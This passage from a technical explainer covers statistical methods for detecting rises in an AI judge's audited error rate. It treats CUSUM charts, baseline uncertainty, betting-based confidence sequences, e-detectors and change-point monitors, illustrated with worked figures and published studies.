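So far, we have assumed that the baseline is exactly 2%. In practice, the team has to estimate it. About 3,000 audits, or six days' worth, are enough to estimate a 2% rate to within half a percentage point, but the ARL is extremely sensitive to even an error of that size. The table shows the average wait for a false alarm if the team assumes a baseline of 2%, designs its CUSUM to detect a rise to 4% and uses a threshold of 6.7.

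| True rate when nothing is wrong | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | More than 40 years |
| 1.8% | 3.6 years |
| 2.0% | 320 days |
| 2.2% | 96 days |
| 2.5% | 23 days |

After six days of baseline audits, every row is plausible. After thirty days, only the middle three rows remain plausible, but the wait across them still ranges from three months to three and a half years.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that estimating the baseline from separate data doesn't remove the problem, because a fixed error can accumulate in a one-sided detector. If the estimate is too low, every audit adds a little too much to the sum on average. The daily chart is less affected because it starts afresh each morning. At a true rate of 2.5%, its false alarms come every 35 days. In *The Effect of Parameter Estimation on Upper-sided Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, Lee, Wang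 and colleagues (2013) also found that estimation error affected the Bernoulli CUSUM more than a simple chart of gaps.

The team can protect itself by designing for the highest plausible baseline. If it assumes 2.2% and resets the threshold to match, the ARL is at least 320 days for any true rate up to 2.2%. The delay after a rise to 4% grows from 1.5 days to 1.9. Lee and colleagues warn that when errors are very rare, a good estimate may require an unrealistic number of items. They suggest combining the data with prior knowledge, or monitoring a continuous measurement instead. For example, auditors could grade each item's quality on a scale.

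Borrowing a threshold from elsewhere is even riskier. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness in clinical risk models, ran one CUSUM design on several groups of patients. In some groups the design missed changes but raised almost no false alarms, while in others it caught every change but raised false alarms. The paper recommends no default threshold and advises choosing a target ARL in advance, then calibrating on healthy data from the population where the monitor will run.

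### Learning the baseline along the way

Some methods don't need a baseline error rate at the start. Bell, Gordon and Pollak proposed one for yes-or-no data in 1994, and *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) gives another. After each new result, the 2012 method splits the history at every possible point and compares the error rates before and after with Fisher's exact test. This test takes the total number of errors as given and considers only how they divide between the two parts, so the calculation doesn't require the unknown baseline. The method keeps the split with the strongest evidence of a change and raises an alarm if that evidence passes a threshold set by simulation.

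Ross and colleagues compared the method with a CUSUM that was given the true error rates before and after the change. Both were designed for an ARL of 500, and the error rate rose from 10% to 20%. When the rise came after 300 observations, the method needed 56 more observations to detect it and the CUSUM needed 44. When the rise came after only 50, the CUSUM still needed 44, but the method needed 163 because it had little data from before the rise to compare the new rate with.

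They also tested a CUSUM with its rates set ten percentage points too high, and its delay rose to 497 observations. This was a harsh test, since that CUSUM treated 20% as normal and the actual rate had risen only to 20%. The new method is weaker at low rates. With a baseline of 1%, its ARL was about 970 instead of the planned 500, so it raises fewer false alarms but detects changes more slowly. An audit team with a month of stable data is probably better off with a CUSUM and a cautious baseline, but a team launching a judge for an unfamiliar task may not have that data.

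### Errors that come in clusters

The ARL calculations also assume that each audit result is independent of the last. Mousavi and Reynolds tested a Bernoulli CUSUM with a baseline of 1% and an ARL of about 29,000 items. A correlation of just 0.1 between neighbouring results cut the ARL to about 12,700, although the overall error rate had not changed. Random selection spreads the audits out, which weakens this correlation but doesn't remove it if a whole day's items share a problem.

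Ordinary day-to-day swings in the error rate also make false alarms more frequent. Suppose a healthy judge's error rate is 1.5% on half of days and 2.5% on the other half. The average is still 2%, but the daily chart now raises a false alarm about every 69 days instead of every 320. The team can check for these swings during the baseline period. If chance were the only source of variation, the daily error count would have a standard deviation of about 3.1. A much larger observed value would mean the standard limits are too tight.

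### A maternity unit's CUSUM

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on randomly audited cases, but reports no trial of the method. Hospitals have more experience using CUSUM charts to track patients' outcomes, and one maternity unit's records show how such a chart behaves when the events are rare.

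Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used data on low Apgar scores from Southmead Hospital in Bristol. A score is low if a newborn gets below 7 out of 10 on a standard health check five minutes after birth. From 2001 to 2004, 0.44% of 15,055 eligible deliveries had a low score. The researchers then replayed the 4,028 eligible deliveries of 2005 in order, as if monitoring them live. The baseline rate was 0.60% for first-time mothers and 0.29% for other mothers, so each group had its own CUSUM. Both charts used a threshold of 1 and were designed to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score.

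The chart for first-time mothers signalled at deliveries 755 and 1,387, and the other chart signalled at deliveries 393 and 811. The year had 27 low scores, ten more than expected from the baseline. The researchers argue that a live chart could have prompted an investigation and perhaps prevented some of the later cases.

The year as a whole looks worse than the baseline, since chance alone would produce 27 or more low scores only about 2% of the time. The individual alarms are weaker evidence. With a threshold of 1, three low scores within about 70 births were enough to trigger an alarm on the first-time mothers' chart. In simulations, that chart's average run length (ARL) was 1,730 deliveries and the other chart's was 3,500. With about 2,000 deliveries in each group, the charts would be expected to give one or two false alarms that year even if nothing had changed.

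Sibanda and Sibanda chose the low threshold because they considered sensitivity more important. Raising it to 1.5 would have increased the ARLs to 4,420 and 9,390 deliveries, but it would also have lengthened the average delay in detecting the planned rise from 710 to 1,300 deliveries for first-time mothers and from 1,460 to 2,710 for the others. The longer delay for the others is more than a year. An audit team with 500 results a day and a 2% baseline collects about as many errors in three days as this unit had low scores in a year, so it can use a much higher threshold.

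## What does a confidence sequence add?

A CUSUM with a fixed threshold eventually raises a false alarm even if the judge never gets worse, and its running sum doesn't show what the error rate is. A confidence sequence improves on both points by giving a range for the error rate after every audit, with at most a 5% chance, or another limit the team chooses, that any of these ranges ever misses the true rate. The most common way to build one uses an idea from gambling.

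### Betting against a claim

Suppose the team wants to test the claim that the error rate is at most 2%. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against this claim on every audit. Each result multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(Y − 0.02),

where Y is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct item, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1.02, an error doubles the wealth and a correct item reduces it by about 2%. The gambler can change λ between audits but has to choose it from past results only. Anyone who could see the next result first would bet only on the errors and get rich at any error rate.

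If the next audit has probability p of finding an error, the multiplier averages 1 + λ(p − 0.02). This is 1 when p is 2% and less than 1 when p is lower. So no strategy can make the wealth grow on average while the claim is true. When p is 4%, the bet above gains an average of 2% per audit.

The multipliers 2 and 0.98 are the likelihood ratios for an error rate of 4% against 2%, and their logarithms are the scores that the CUSUM adds up. The gambler's wealth is therefore a CUSUM without the floor at zero, except that it multiplies the ratios instead of adding their logarithms. In the 118 audits from the earlier CUSUM example, the wealth falls to 0.81 over the first ten correct items, peaks at 3.89 on the third error and ends at 0.75.

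The same formula works when Y is any grade between 0 and 1, so auditors could give partial marks. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) proves that every fair game against a claimed average for such data takes this form, with some rule for choosing λ.

### Why the wealth rarely reaches 20

In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville proved a limit on how lucky such a gambler can be. If wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and can't grow on average, then

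P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For a false-alarm probability of 5%, 1/α is 20, so the team sounds the alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

This works because a rule for when to stop can't make a game with no expected gain profitable on average. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the average final wealth is therefore still at most 1. If the gambler reaches 20 with probability q, those successes contribute at least 20q to the average, and the other outcomes can't contribute less than zero. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5%. This bound holds for any number of audits, however often anyone looks at the results. With the bet above and a true rate of exactly 2%, the chance of reaching 20 is about 4%, below the bound because the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

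Statisticians use a more general term, *e-process*, for a running score of this kind. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, defines it as a nonnegative score that starts at 1 and, if the claim is true, has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. A stopping time is set by a rule that uses only the information available so far. "Stop after the first day with 15 errors" is such a rule, but "stop just before the next error" isn't, because it requires knowing when that error will occur.

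The threshold of 20 corresponds to 3.0 on the CUSUM's scale. A CUSUM with a higher threshold of 3.5 still raises a false alarm about every 12 days, but without the floor, 3.0 is enough to keep the chance of ever having one below 5%. The CUSUM gets a fresh chance of a false alarm each time it returns to the floor, whereas the gambler's wealth keeps shrinking while the judge is healthy. The drawback is that the gambler has to win back those losses before a later rise in the error rate can trigger the alarm.

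The guarantee holds if the error rate varies, as long as it stays below 2%. If a healthy judge's rate swings between 1.5% and 2.5%, the claim is false on days when the rate is above 2%, and a gambler who bet more on those days could reach 20 more easily.

### Choosing the size of the bet

On a stream with a 4% error rate, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of

0.04 ln 2 + 0.96 ln 0.98 ≈ 0.0079

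per audit (the exact second multiplier is 0.96/0.98). Since ln 20 is 3.0, the wealth needs about 380 audits to reach 20, which is less than a day's work for the auditors. Allowing for the jump past 20 makes the average slightly more than 400.

A bet designed for an error rate of 4% can do poorly at other rates. If the true rate is 2.5%, the gambler's wealth tends to shrink even though the claim being tested is false. The next table compares this bet with a smaller one designed for 3%, and with splitting the starting wealth equally between the two. The figures leave out the amount by which wealth overshoots 20.

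| True error rate | Bet for 3% (λ = 0.51) | Bet for 4% (λ = 1.02) | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,350 audits | 3,800 audits | 1,620 audits |
| 4% | 470 audits | 380 audits | 410 audits |

Splitting the wealth is safe because the total is always at least half of what the better bet would have earned alone. It is also valid because the average of two fair games is fair. Extending the split to a range of bets is called the method of mixtures. The weights on the bets affect how soon the alarm comes after a real rise, but not the limit on false alarms.

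Waudby-Smith and Ramdas instead adjust the bet as results come in. They recommend a λ that is larger when past results have varied little and that shrinks as audits accumulate. In their simulations, the intervals were much narrower than those from older methods, especially for data with low variance, such as audits that rarely find an error.

Li tested an e-process against two older detectors on data from language-model judges. One of these, the rolling test, raised the frequent false alarms described earlier. The other, a Page–Hinkley detector related to the CUSUM, stayed within its false-alarm limit after calibration on healthy data but missed a subtle real change. The e-process needed no calibration data, stayed within its limit and detected every change that its budget of labelled items allowed it to detect.

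### From a test to an interval

A single game tests only one error rate, so to build an interval, the team sets up a separate game for every candidate rate m, replacing 0.02 in the multiplier with m. Each gambler can divide the starting wealth between a bet that the true rate is higher than m and a bet that it is lower. After each audit, the interval contains every m whose gambler has less than 20. The interval leaves out the true rate only if the gambler betting against that rate reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening.

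These intervals form a *confidence sequence*. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that the difference from ordinary intervals is the position of the words "for every t". If θ is the true rate and C(t) the interval after t audits, the two guarantees are:

- Ordinary intervals: for every t, P(θ is in C(t)) ≥ 95%.
- A confidence sequence: P(for every t, θ is in C(t)) ≥ 95%.

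Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that the second guarantee also covers an interval chosen at any random time, even in hindsight. A critic could search a year of intervals for the most alarming one, and it would still have at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate.

Intervals can also show that the error rate is below a given level, which a one-sided CUSUM can't. If the true rate is 2%, a gambler who bets that it is below 3% needs about 1,540 audits for their wealth to reach 20. The team could therefore report after roughly three days that the rate is below 3%, and further checks wouldn't weaken the guarantee.

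### How wide are the intervals?

The guarantee makes the intervals wider, but the amount depends heavily on the method. Suppose 10,000 audits have found 200 errors, so that the observed rate is 2%. The table gives several 95% intervals:

| Method | Approximate interval | Valid at every look? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Wald) interval | 1.7% to 2.3% | No |
| Mixture of bets concentrated on low error rates | 1.6% to 2.5% | Yes |
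| Closed-form empirical-Bernstein interval | 1.2% to 2.8% | Yes |
| Normal mixture that ignores the observed variance | 0.5% to 3.5% | Yes |

The last method assumes only that each result lies between 0 and 1, so its intervals must be wide enough for the largest possible variance, 0.25, which is that of a fair coin toss. With a 2% error rate, the variance is only about 0.02, so most of that width is unnecessary.

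An empirical-Bernstein interval estimates the scatter from the data. Let V be the sum of the squared differences between each result and the average of all earlier results. When V is at least 1, one formula from Howard and colleagues puts the limits of the 95% interval after t audits at

observed rate ± [1.7√(V(ln ln 2V + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln 2V + 13]/t.

Here V is about 196, which gives a margin of 0.75 percentage points. The formula is convenient for a spreadsheet, but its approximations make the interval wider than necessary. Howard and colleagues recommend mixtures unless the team particularly wants a simple formula. Mixtures need a computer to solve an equation at each step.

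They also recommend tuning a mixture for the sample size that matters most, because no method can be as narrow as possible at every size. A rough guess at that size is good enough, since in their example a normal mixture extends 3.0 standard errors either side of the estimate at its best size and 3.6 at a hundred times that size. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side.

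Putting an estimated variance into a formula designed for normally distributed data can produce intervals that miss the true error rate too often. Howard and colleagues found this in 1,000 simulated streams of 100,000 observations each, with an error rate of 1%. The empirical-Bernstein intervals kept their coverage guarantee and were only slightly wider in large samples.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also compared a betting bound with an ordinary bound that divided its allowance for false alarms among successive checks. The betting bound was tighter at every sample size they tried, even when the ordinary bound was checked only after every 25 results.

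### What the interval estimates when the rate moves

The intervals so far assume a constant error rate. If the rate changes, they have no single true value to contain. Howard and colleagues' empirical-Bernstein method estimates the *running mean rate*, which is the true error rate averaged over all audits to date. If a judge's error rate is 1% for the first 5,000 audits and 3% for the next 5,000, its running mean rate after all 10,000 is 2%.

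That example also shows how adaptive bets can raise a false alarm. A gambler who bets nothing during the first half and then bets against 2% will probably reach 20 within about 1,400 audits, because the current rate is 3%. But the running mean rate hasn't risen above 2%, so an alarm about the running mean would be false. Howard and colleagues avoid this by mixing bets whose sizes stay fixed from the start, so gains in bad periods have to make up for losses in good ones.

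For a fixed bet size β between 0 and 1, their score is

exp(βS − ψ(β)V), with ψ(β) = −ln(1 − β) − β,

where S is the number of errors so far minus the number expected from the true rates. Nobody knows S, but the score's average over a range of β has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. The team can therefore work out the largest S that would keep this average below 40. Dividing that value by the number of audits gives the margin to subtract from the observed rate for a one-sided lower bound.

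A changing rate also rules out a common way to narrow the interval. When the rate is constant, the team can keep only the values that appear in every interval so far, since the true rate should be in all of them. If the rate drifts, the early and late intervals may not overlap, which would leave no values. Howard and colleagues recommend using only the current interval in that case.

### The Podkopaev–Ramdas monitor

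Podkopaev and Ramdas turned these bounds into an alarm for harmful changes. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance and a limit on the false-alarm probability, such as one percentage point and 5%.
2. Use audits from a healthy period to calculate an upper bound on the baseline rate. With half of the 5% assigned to this step, the bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low.
3. After each new audit or batch of audits, calculate a lower bound on the running mean rate. The chance that this bound is ever too high is also at most 2.5%.
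4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

As long as the running mean rate stays within the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if the upper bound is below the true baseline or the lower bound is above the true running mean rate. Each of these errors has a probability of at most 2.5%, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Uncertainty in the baseline was a serious weakness of the CUSUM, and this limit accounts for it.

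In the running example, the alarm line is about 3.2%. If the error rate is 4% from the first day of monitoring, the closed-form bound crosses the line after about 31 days. A single fixed bet against 3.2%, designed to detect a rise to 4%, takes only about eight days. A CUSUM with one false alarm every 320 days takes 1.5 days, partly because 4% is easier to distinguish from 2% than from 3.2%. The CUSUM has a less demanding task, since it would also respond to many rises that the team had decided to tolerate.

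The team can also use a relative tolerance, such as a 50% increase over the baseline, or a fixed limit on the error rate. GLIDE's *Monitors* uses a fixed limit, which is the highest running mean rate the user will accept. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* keeps the same alarm rule but adds automated labels for items no expert has checked.

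### How well did it work in tests?

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested the monitor on simulated data with two overlapping classes. They used 1,000 labelled points to estimate the baseline and set a tolerance of five percentage points. They then changed the share of one class and ran the monitor on up to 2,000 new points, repeating this 250 times for each of 20 shares. The monitor detected harmful changes more often and with fewer labels when its bounds adapted to the variance, and betting bounds performed best.

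A second simulation changed the class shares gradually, one step every 200 points. The betting bounds assume a constant rate, so only the empirical-Bernstein bound remained valid. It consistently detected the harmful rise in the running mean rate.

The researchers also ran tests with real images. They trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it blurred, shifted or scribbled-over versions in batches of 50. The tolerance was ten percentage points. Across 50 runs, only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger the alarm, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. Tests with five networks gave the same result. In another test, the classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and it made an error if the set left out the correct label. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest was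 consistently harmful.

The digit test is a good argument for auditing outcomes instead of watching the inputs, because a person looking at the images would probably have ignored the one change that mattered. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested a method that looks for any departure from a stable stream. It often missed a harmful change that was present from the first observation, because it had no data from before the change for comparison. It also reacted to slow drift in much the same way whether or not the drift was harmful.

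But these experiments mostly gave the monitor favourable conditions. In the image tests and the first simulation, the changed data arrived from the start, and in the gradual simulation the change began after only 200 points. An audit team is more likely to face a rise in the error rate after weeks or months of good results.

### Why late changes take so long to detect

Suppose the first 10,000 audits come from a judge with a 2% error rate, and the rate then jumps to 4%. After k more audits, the running mean rate is

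(200 + 0.04k)/(10,000 + k).

The average reaches 3%, halfway between the old and new rates, only when k is 10,000, which takes 20 days at 500 audits a day. It approaches 4% but never reaches it. If a year of healthy audits came before the jump, the average would take another year to reach 3%.

The alarm comes even later, because the lower bound must also cross the alarm line. The next table uses the closed-form bound and an alarm line of 3.2%, with delays counted from the day of the rise.

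| Healthy monitoring before the rise | Running mean rate reaches 3.2% | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | At once | 31 days |
| 20 days | 32 days | 81 days |
| 100 days | 158 days | 244 days |

In the middle row, the judge would pass about 81,000 extra wrong items before the alarm. A sharper bet doesn't solve the problem. The single bet that detected a rise at the start in eight days needs about 88 days to detect one that begins after 20 healthy days, because by then its wealth has fallen to less than a trillionth of a unit.

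The guarantee limits false alarms and doesn't cover response speed, so none of this violates it. For the first 20 days after the rise in the middle row, an alarm would even count as false under the monitor's definition, because the running mean rate would still be at most one percentage point above the true baseline of 2%. GLIDE's documentation warns about this slow response and notes that averaging only recent batches makes a monitor more sensitive.

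The running mean can also remain high after a fault is fixed. If a judge has a 6% error rate for its first week and 2% after a repair, the running mean stays above 3.2% for another 16 days. An alarm during that time would correctly reflect the average since monitoring began, but the team would find no current fault in the judge.

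## How can a change that comes late be caught quickly?

A gambler who has bet for months against a judge with an acceptable error rate has to win back the money lost before a late rise in that rate can set off the alarm. A gambler who started on the day of the rise would have no losses to recover, but nobody knows that day in advance. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) therefore start a new gambler at every possible time and combine the gamblers' winnings into one score, the e-detector.

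The idea of restarting dates back to at least 1971, when the statistician Gary Lorden proposed starting a new sequential test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any of them gave a positive result. An e-detector also tracks how much each gambler has won, so several gamblers with moderate winnings can trigger the alarm together.

### A new gambler at every audit

Each gambler starts with 1 unit just before one of the audits and then bets on every result that follows. All of them make the same bet, so audit t multiplies everyone's wealth by the same number, e_t. With the bet from the previous section, e_t is 2 for an error and about 0.98 for a correct item. There are two simple ways to combine the gamblers:

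- the sum of everyone's wealth: R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) · e_t
- the wealth of the most successful gambler: C_t = max(1, C_{t−1}) · e_t

Both scores start at 0. In the sum, the 1 is the new gambler's stake. In the maximum, the new gambler takes the lead whenever the previous leader has less than 1 unit. Neither formula requires tracking individual gamblers, so each update takes one line of arithmetic.

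Here are both scores for the 118 audits from the earlier CUSUM example:

| Audits | Result | Sum R | Maximum C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 correct | 8.9 | 0.98 |
| 11 | Error | 19.9 | 2.00 |
| 12–31 | 20 correct | 29.4 | 1.32 |
| 32 | Error | 60.8 | 2.65 |
| 33–37 | 5 correct | 59.5 | 2.39 |
| 38 | Error | 121.0 | 4.78 |
| 39–118 | 80 correct | 62.0 | 0.98 |

The sum rises during the first ten correct items only because each audit adds a new stake. By the end, 118 gamblers have put in 118 units and hold 62 between them, an overall loss. If the error rate is exactly 2%, the sum grows by an average of 1 per audit, and a useful threshold has to be in the thousands.

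### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the team raises an alarm when the sum first reaches b, and let T be the number of audits up to that point. If the error rate never exceeds 2%, no gambler can expect to hold more than 1 unit at any stopping time. T gamblers have started by the time of the alarm, so their combined wealth can't average more than the average of T. But their combined wealth at the alarm is at least b. Therefore

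b ≤ E₀[R_T] ≤ E₀[T],

and the average run length (ARL) is at least b audits. If there is some chance that the alarm never sounds, the ARL is infinite and the result still holds. The same threshold works for the maximum, which is never larger than the sum and so can't reach b any sooner.

In the running example, a threshold of 160,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 160,000 audits, or 320 days. The team doesn't need simulations to find this threshold.

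### The CUSUM as a special case

To test a baseline rate p₀ against a higher rate p₁, Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use a bet of size

λ = (p₁ − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₀)).

For rates of 2% and 4%, this is 1.02, the bet used above. The logarithms of its multipliers are the Bernoulli CUSUM's scores w, so taking logarithms of the maximum recursion gives

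ln C_t = max(0, ln C_{t−1}) + w.

This is the CUSUM's running sum, except that the CUSUM replaces any negative result with zero immediately and this formula does so one audit later. An alarm when C reaches b is therefore the same as a CUSUM alarm at a threshold of ln b. The sum version likewise generalises the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, an alternative to the CUSUM from the 1960s.

However, the guaranteed threshold is much too high for the maximum. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, show that a CUSUM with threshold h has an ARL of more than e^h, and derive a constant that multiplies e^h to give a closer estimate. In the running example, that constant is nearly 200. The next table compares the three options for a team that wants an ARL of at least 320 days. The figures are approximate, and the delays assume that each score is at its starting value when the rate rises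 to 4%.

| Monitor | Threshold for R or C | Actual ARL | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, simulated threshold (the usual CUSUM) | 810 | 320 days | 1.5 days |
| Sum, guaranteed threshold | 160,000 | 400 days | 1.7 days |
| Maximum, guaranteed threshold | 160,000 | 170 years | 2.8 days |

The sum loses little because its guarantee is nearly exact. The only slack comes from the last error, which usually takes the sum past 160,000. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum when nobody can simulate a reliable threshold.

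These delays are also close to the worst case, because any score left over from the healthy period can only make the alarm come sooner. A late change therefore takes no longer to detect than an early one. The previous section's single bet against 3.2% took eight days to detect an immediate rise to 4%, but 88 days when the rise followed 20 healthy days. If the team starts a new copy of that bet at every audit and raises an alarm when the sum of the copies reaches 160,000, it detects the rise in about nine days in both cases. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the sum limits only how often false alarms occur, while the single bet limited the chance of ever having one.

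### What the team no longer has to assume

A simulated threshold is reliable only if the simulation's assumptions hold, and these usually include independent audits and a constant error rate. The e-detector requires only that, while the judge is healthy, the chance of an error on each audit, given all the earlier results, is no more than the baseline. As with a single gambler, the rate can vary below that level and auditors can give partial marks. The condition fails if errors come in clusters and one error pushes the chance of another above the 2% baseline. The team would then have to set a baseline high enough to cover those clusters.

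The team doesn't have to know the size of the rise either. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the team can mix bets of different sizes as before.

Shin and colleagues illustrate this with eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose form varied too much for a simple statistical model. They tested whether the team's average points difference, at first no better than −1, had risen above +1. They assumed only that no game would be won by more than 80 points, and they set the ARL to at least 1,000 games, or about twelve seasons. The sum, averaged over 190 bets, raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, in the first season after the star player LeBron James returned. The maximum, with the same threshold, raised one on 6 February 2016. The example isn't really a test of the method, because the researchers already knew about the return.

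Their simulation is a stricter comparison, in which the chance of a success rose from 50% to 60% and the target ARL was 500 observations. A CUSUM that was given both rates and an exact simulated threshold had a worst average delay of 91 observations. A common alternative that estimates the new rate from the data, also with an exact threshold, had a worst average delay of 124. The sum e-detector was given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, and used the guaranteed threshold. Its worst average delay fell between those two, and it was faster than the CUSUM for changes that came late in the run. It also had the fewest false alarms before the change in most settings.

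### A limit on early alarms

An ARL guarantee on its own allows a monitor to raise many of its false alarms early, as the earlier examples from Ramdas showed. E-detectors rule this out. If T is the time of the alarm and b the threshold, then for every fixed t,

P₀(T ≤ t) ≤ t/b.

The proof is almost the same as before. The team stops at the alarm or at audit t, whichever comes first. At most t gamblers have started by then, so the average score is at most t. The score is at least b whenever an alarm has sounded, so b times the chance of an alarm is at most t. With a threshold b of 160,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.3% on the first day and 9.4% in the first month.

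The earlier chart has an ARL of 100 and a 10% chance of an immediate false alarm. It satisfies the t/b bound only if b is at most 10, so by this measure its ARL counts as no more than 10.

The bound also holds when the length of monitoring depends on the results, with t replaced by the average length. This matters if managers keep monitoring a judge that looks suspicious and stop early on one that looks fine. Ramdas constructs a monitor that keeps the chance of a false alarm within t/10 at every fixed time t but can exceed the bound when the length depends on the results. Half of its healthy streams have a false alarm somewhere in the first five steps, and the other half have one at step 20. Someone who can tell the two kinds apart after one step might watch the first kind for five steps and the second for only one. The average is then three steps, so an e-detector with b = 10 would have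 at most a 30% chance of a false alarm, but this observer sees one 50% of the time.

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* also proves the converse, that any alarm rule that satisfies the bound for every such way of choosing when to stop is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold of b.

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that a tighter guarantee need not slow detection much when observations are independent. Under a technical condition, a single e-detector can satisfy the bound and still achieve, to a first approximation, the best possible delay, which grows in proportion to the logarithm of the required ARL.

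### Counting audits instead of days

Audit teams don't always check 500 items a day. There are holidays, and experts get called away to other work. If a new gambler starts each morning, the allowed chance of a false alarm grows by the same amount on a day with 20 audits as on a day with 500. If a new gambler starts at every audit, it grows with the number of audits:

P₀(alarm by the end of monitoring) ≤ (average number of audits by then)/b.

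With b = 160,000, the chance of a false alarm in a month is at most 9.4% at 500 audits a day and at most 1.9% at 100 a day. The ARL is still at least 160,000 audits, which is 1,600 days at 100 a day. Detection also takes more days at the slower pace, because there is less new evidence each day.

Ramdas shows that this works even when the schedule depends on earlier results. The team could double its audits after a bad day, for example, as long as it decides before seeing the new results. It could also count expert time instead of audits, so that a three-hour item counts for more than a five-minute one.

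### Limiting the chance of ever having a false alarm

An e-detector with a fixed threshold may still raise a false alarm eventually, because new stakes keep arriving. To limit the chance of this ever happening, the team can give the gamblers unequal stakes that add up to no more than 1 over an endless future. If π_t is the stake of the gambler who starts at audit t, the sum becomes

W_t = (W_{t−1} + π_t) · e_t.

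The total staked never exceeds 1, so W is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the chance that W ever reaches 20 for a healthy judge is at most 5%.

Saha and Ramdas suggest stakes proportional to 1/(t(1 + ln t)²), which shrink only slightly faster than 1/t. The first gambler gets 0.59 units, and the one who starts after 20 days gets less than a millionth of a unit. A gambler with a smaller stake needs more evidence to reach 20, but wealth grows exponentially after the error rate rises, so the extra delay depends only on the logarithm of the stake. In the running example, a rise to 4% takes about three days to detect after 20 healthy days, about four days after a healthy year, and about four and a half after ten healthy years.

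The earlier scheme that divided 5% among separate daily tests gave the same lifetime guarantee but took about seven weeks to detect a rise that came after the first year. A CUSUM designed to keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% for one year takes 2.3 days, so extending that limit indefinitely adds less than two days to the delay at the end of the first year. With the indefinite limit, the delay grows slowly with the time before the change and has no fixed upper limit.

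### When nobody knows the baseline

All of these e-detectors need a stated baseline to test, such as 2%. Saha and Ramdas remove that requirement by running a separate e-detector for every possible baseline and raising an alarm only when all of them have reached the threshold. The alarm then means that no constant error rate explains the whole stream. Their method keeps the same guarantees and can detect a fall as well as a rise. It can't detect a judge that was faulty from its first day, because a constant 4% is one of the possible baselines. Like the method of Ross and colleagues, it needs a reasonable amount of data from before the change.

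Backward confidence sequences, which Shubhanshu Shekhar and Aaditya Ramdas introduced in 2023, use intervals for the same purpose. One confidence sequence runs forwards from the first audit, and another runs backwards from the latest audit, so its first intervals use only the most recent results. If the error rate has never changed, both should contain it. The method raises an alarm when no single rate is consistent with both. If a judge has made errors on 2% of items for months and on 4% since last week, the forward intervals will be narrow and close to 2%, while the backward ones will settle near 4% and eventually exclude 2%.

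This gives the team an estimate of the current error rate to compare with the old one, which an e-detector's score doesn't provide. But a new backward sequence starts at every audit, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. The intervals therefore have to be much wider than ordinary 95% intervals to keep false alarms rare.

### Testing for a violation at any moment

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the error rate has exceeded a limit at any moment, while Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether its average since the start has exceeded the limit. The earlier judge's error rate went from 1% to 3% halfway through 10,000 audits, so its running mean never exceeds 2% during those audits, and an alarm saying that it had would be false. Under the stricter definition, with the same 2% limit, the judge has been in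 violation since audit 5,001 and an alarm is correct. The stricter definition is usually better for a team that wants to know whether the judge is safe to use today.

Their monitor is a single gambler who starts at the beginning, as in the previous section. The gambler sizes each bet using the results so far, and bets only when their average is above the limit. This avoids losses while the average is below the limit. But if the gambler uses the whole history, the average rises slowly after a late change, like the running mean discussed before, and this delays the betting. Timans and colleagues acknowledge this delay, and their worst-case bound on it grows in proportion to the time before the change.

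They shorten the delay by using only a window of recent results, but warn that this can cause more false alarms. Choosing each bet from recent results preserves the guarantee, because the bet still depends only on the past, but recalculating the gambler's wealth from recent results alone breaks it, because this erases old losses without counting the new start as another chance of a false alarm.

In the main simulation, an image classifier had to flag pictures of an unfamiliar kind, whose share of the stream rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. The limits on the error rate and on false alarms were both 10%, and the window was 50 steps. Over 50 runs, comparing the average error with the error limit gave quick alarms but too many false ones. All the betting methods kept false alarms within the limit, and the proposed one followed the true error rate most closely. On satellite images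 whose content changed over several years, it also had the shortest delays among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee.

These streams lasted only about 1,500 to 2,000 steps, or three or four days of audits in the running example, so they are little guide to what happens when a judge fails after working well for a year. To catch such a late failure, the team can start a new copy of the same test at every audit and add up the copies' scores, which turns the test into an e-detector. The team then has to choose between equal stakes, which keep the delay short but allow occasional false alarms, and shrinking stakes, which limit the chance of ever having a false alarm.

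## How far can a few audits be stretched?

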